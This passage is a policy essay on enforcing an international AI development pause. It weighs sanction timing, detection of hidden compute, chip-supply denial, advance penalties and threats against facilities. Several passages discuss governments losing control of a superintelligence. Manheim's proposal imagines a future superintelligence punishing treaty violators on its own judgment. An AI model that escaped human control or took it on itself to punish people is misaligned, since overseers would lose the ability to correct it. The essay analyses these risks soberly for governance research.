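Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development until the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it advances largely by picking up the leader's ideas and has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer. After a one-year pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan takes these inputs from a scenario and doesn't present them as estimates.

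Few sanctions work that fast. The European Union's rising tariffs over American export subsidies, probably the clearest success in trade law, took seven months to get the subsidies repealed. Suppose the parties to an AI agreement needed another two months to discover a breach and agree on a response. A sanction that worked as quickly as the EU's would then stop a breach in time if it began at the start of Gan's pause, but would be nearly two weeks late if it began after one year and more than three months late if it began after two.

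Other states have more time if the violator still has to build a data centre. According to Finke, the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far is around 4 months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Based on these figures, he recommends that states give 4 months' notice before leaving an agreement, so that members can leave soon enough to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly starts building. Most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined require longer notice.

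A short notice period for withdrawal makes an agreement easier to join, but it gives the other members only four months to dissuade a state that wants to race. The draft described by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team allows 12 months, during which the departing state must help disable its own clusters of AI chips.

### A breach that nobody can undo

A state can shut down an undeclared data centre or readmit inspectors, but it may be unable to reverse the training of a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The files for the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte each, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and training normally creates many copies. A government that deleted every copy could not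 prove to its rivals that it had done so.

A sanction that ends on compliance works best when the target can show that it has complied. If the sender can never be sure that the model is gone, it may keep the sanction in place, so the target has less reason to delete the model.

Stopping the violator after its first forbidden model could still be very valuable, since Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could help to build a worse one. The sender could demand that the violator give up chips or accept inspectors, both of which are easier to check than whether the model has been deleted. Barnett warns that governments would then also have to monitor small groups of chips capable of running the model, which may be prohibitively difficult.

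The violator may also lose its lead, even if it keeps its model. In one of Gan's simulations, the country that is behind violates a 36-month pause from the first day, while the leader observes it in full. The violator overtakes the paused leader, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after it restarts. Once the violator is ahead, it has no leader to learn from, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. Its breach therefore does lasting damage only if it can use its temporary lead to gain something permanent.

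### A gain larger than any penalty

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper calls the technical possibility of such an advantage "deeply uncertain". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes it seriously enough to argue that states would act against a rival that pursued one.

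Even a small chance of such an advantage could outweigh a large sanction. If a government valued dominance at $20 trillion, a 5% chance of it would be worth $1 trillion. In the earlier example, a complete ban on technology trade cost China $60 billion a year. At that rate, the ban would have to last almost 17 years to offset the gain, even if the violator were certain it would be imposed and gave later losses the same weight as immediate ones.

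The gain is this large only if a fairly short lead brings dominance and the violator keeps control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt both conditions. They suggest that AI may give dominance only over rivals that are many steps behind, and that rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing the leading model. AI that rapidly improved itself might still create that gap, but it would also raise the chance that no government controlled the resulting AI.

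They express this in a table of illustrative payoffs. Each state gets 3 if neither races. On the usual view, a state that races alone gets 4, but they lower this to 3 to reflect their objections. If the payoff is 4, a penalty has to take away more than 1 on average to make restraint the better choice, whereas at 3 almost any penalty is enough because racing alone brings no advantage. Despite these numbers, they conclude that enforcement would have to be very strong, with severe economic sanctions as a baseline, and might have to respond to quite small deviations.

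Fear of the technology could reduce the gain much further. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) points out that, unlike nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its builders too. Suppose the government that expects to gain $1 trillion also sees a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe it values at minus $100 trillion. Its expected gain falls to $100 billion, and two years of the trade ban would cost it more than that. If it sees a 1% chance, its expected gain is zero and it has no reason to cheat.

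Governments that sign the same agreement may not fear the danger equally. The one most likely to cheat is the one that thinks the danger is smallest or its own engineers are best. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. By comparison, they say, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

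Fear also affects the state imposing sanctions. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce an agreement. Their worry makes the threat of an expensive sanction more credible, but it doesn't make the sanction work faster.

### Slow or disputed detection

A sanction can't start until the other parties know about or suspect the breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking an agreement into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared computing power. It finds that the search for undeclared computing power breaks down first as the amount needed for a breach falls.

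Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a forbidden model took 10,000 chips today, it would take about 370 after three years at the lowest rate, or about three after two years at the highest. An agreement could slow this trend by restricting research, though Barnett expects such restrictions to be hard to verify. For now, the problem is less severe because relatively few large data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power.

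Detection can deter a breach even when it is uncertain. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating and 3.2 from a successful secret breach. If the other side finds out in time and resumes its own development, the cheating country gets only 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery therefore makes cheating no better than complying. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring is reassuring only if governments calculate as the model assumes.

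Monitoring also has to become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks. In the example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once that time falls below 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

Gan's model has no economic sanctions, but suppose a sanction lowered the payoff of a violator caught in time by another 1. A 22% chance of discovery would then be enough to deter a violation, and the countries could afford the monitoring as long as they had at least 4.4 months to respond. The agreement would still hold after two years, when they would have 5.7 months. An economic penalty can therefore strengthen the threat to resume development, provided the violator believes the sender would impose it.

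Discovering a breach quickly doesn't help if governments then argue about it for years, as the United States and Russia did over the 9M729 missile. Aarne and Petrie note that if chips could prove compliance almost in real time, a violator would have to complete a decisive breach extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. Such proof wouldn't cover chips outside the system. The parties could also set a smaller penalty for refusing an inspection, because they can establish a refusal in a day, while proving a secret training run may take months.

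### A violator that expects to escape punishment

A government might accept that a sanction would be painful and still expect it not to last. Suppose a sanction costs the violator 10 a year, and the violator's discount factor is 0.9. A permanent sanction costs 100 in present value. If the violator expects its new AI to free it from the sanction after two years, the cost is only 19. A breach worth 50 then looks attractive, even though the sender has threatened the same sanction.

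AI could free a state from a sanction by making it so productive that it no longer needed foreign goods, markets or loans, or by giving it enough military power to force other governments to lift the sanction.

Penalties that come too late may undermine Finke's account of why great powers would comply. Some proposals would let the parties control one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' development. Finke expects that without such control, material penalties would be minor and states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A bad reputation hurts a state only as long as it needs other states to deal with it. Finke acknowledges that this depends on whether countries with and without advanced AI would continue to gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

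There are good reasons to doubt that a violator could quickly escape the penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which makes it seem unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. A state with the best AI model would also need chips, and few countries can supply the machines and memory to make them. Chips wear out and become obsolete, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out, so a violator cut off from new ones would gradually lose computing power.

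However, a violator's expectations matter more than the truth. If its leaders wrongly believe that AI will soon make them independent, the threat of a long sanction will not stop them, and both sides will suffer the sanction.

### Denial through the supply of chips

Unlike punishment, which works by changing the violator's mind, denial takes away what the violator needs for the breach. It can therefore succeed against a government that expects an enormous gain or thinks it will escape punishment.

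It can also be more worthwhile for the sender, because the benefit starts immediately. The three-year sanction in the earlier example needed a 74% chance of success to be worthwhile. A chip ban that had the same cost but prevented the breach from the start would need only a 54% chance, because the benefit would be worth 50 today instead of 36.45. But if the sender had to maintain the ban permanently, the cost would rise to 100, and the ban would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work.

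Denial is more practical for AI than for most technologies because few companies make the chips. Scher estimates, while calling the claim speculative, that about three factories make all the main processing components for leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Barnett wants governments to preserve this concentration by limiting exports of chip-making equipment.

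The effect of denial depends mostly on how many chips the violator already has. Suppose a training run would take three months on 100,000 chips. If the sender stops deliveries when the violator has 80,000, the run still takes less than four months. If the violator has only 10,000, it takes two and a half years, which is long enough for economic sanctions to work too. Denial works much better against a country that is still buying its chips than against the United States or China, unless the agreement has already placed their existing chips under outside control.

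A partial ban might even speed up a breach. Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe a state that believes it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it and decides to "dash for the finish line". Other states with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and race as well. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the draft's safeguards against such failures would work.

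### Penalties agreed before the breach

States could also address the lack of time by setting the penalty in advance. A deposit that a state forfeits as soon as others prove a breach would work even if nobody could undo the breach. But the deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh the violator's expected gain. With an 80% chance of detection, deterring a breach worth $1 trillion would take a deposit of more than $1.25 trillion, which no government is likely to hand over. Smaller deposits could still deter lesser breaches, such as hiding chips, before they led to a dangerous model.

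Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a different kind of advance penalty, which a future superintelligence would enforce. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. If the superintelligence understood this agreement and shared ordinary human ideas of treachery, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to create it, or even punish them. Manheim thinks wide publicity would make it hard to keep the agreement out of the system's training data.

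Unlike a self-harming sanction, the proposal would not require any state to close its market or give up exports. It would also take effect just when the violator expected to be beyond punishment. Manheim concedes that a superintelligence might not care about the agreement, but he argues that such a system would be untrustworthy, so its creators would be foolish to build it.

A government that expected its AI to obey orders would probably not accept this reply, and it would also have the strongest reason to cheat. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally". The agreement could make a hesitant government more cautious, but other states could not safely rely on it in place of their own penalties.

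Governments could apply the same principle to penalties they impose themselves. They would have to write it into the treaty, because the general law of countermeasures would not allow such penalties.

### Threats against facilities

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that promises and economic pressure are too weak for this problem, and write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." They propose that states deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that seeks dominance, with measures ranging from covert interference to physical attack. States could carry out this threat before the project was complete, and doing so might cost their own consumers very little.

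A state whose facility was attacked could strike back, and the states most likely to break the agreement have nuclear weapons. Retaliation would hurt the attacking state's people far more than higher prices would. This makes the threat of attack hard to believe, for the same reason that Schelling doubted America's nuclear threat of 1954. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because less violent interference would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AI projects may become much better protected, leaving only the most dangerous threats. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a forbidden model.

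They add that the threat would work only for a time, since developers may eventually stop needing large data centres that others can find and attack. They do not reject the threat outright, because an unrestrained AI race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. Scher treats destroying facilities as a last resort.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that states could use the threat alone as leverage to obtain inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance. Inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely. They would also reveal a forbidden project earlier, giving economic penalties more time to work.
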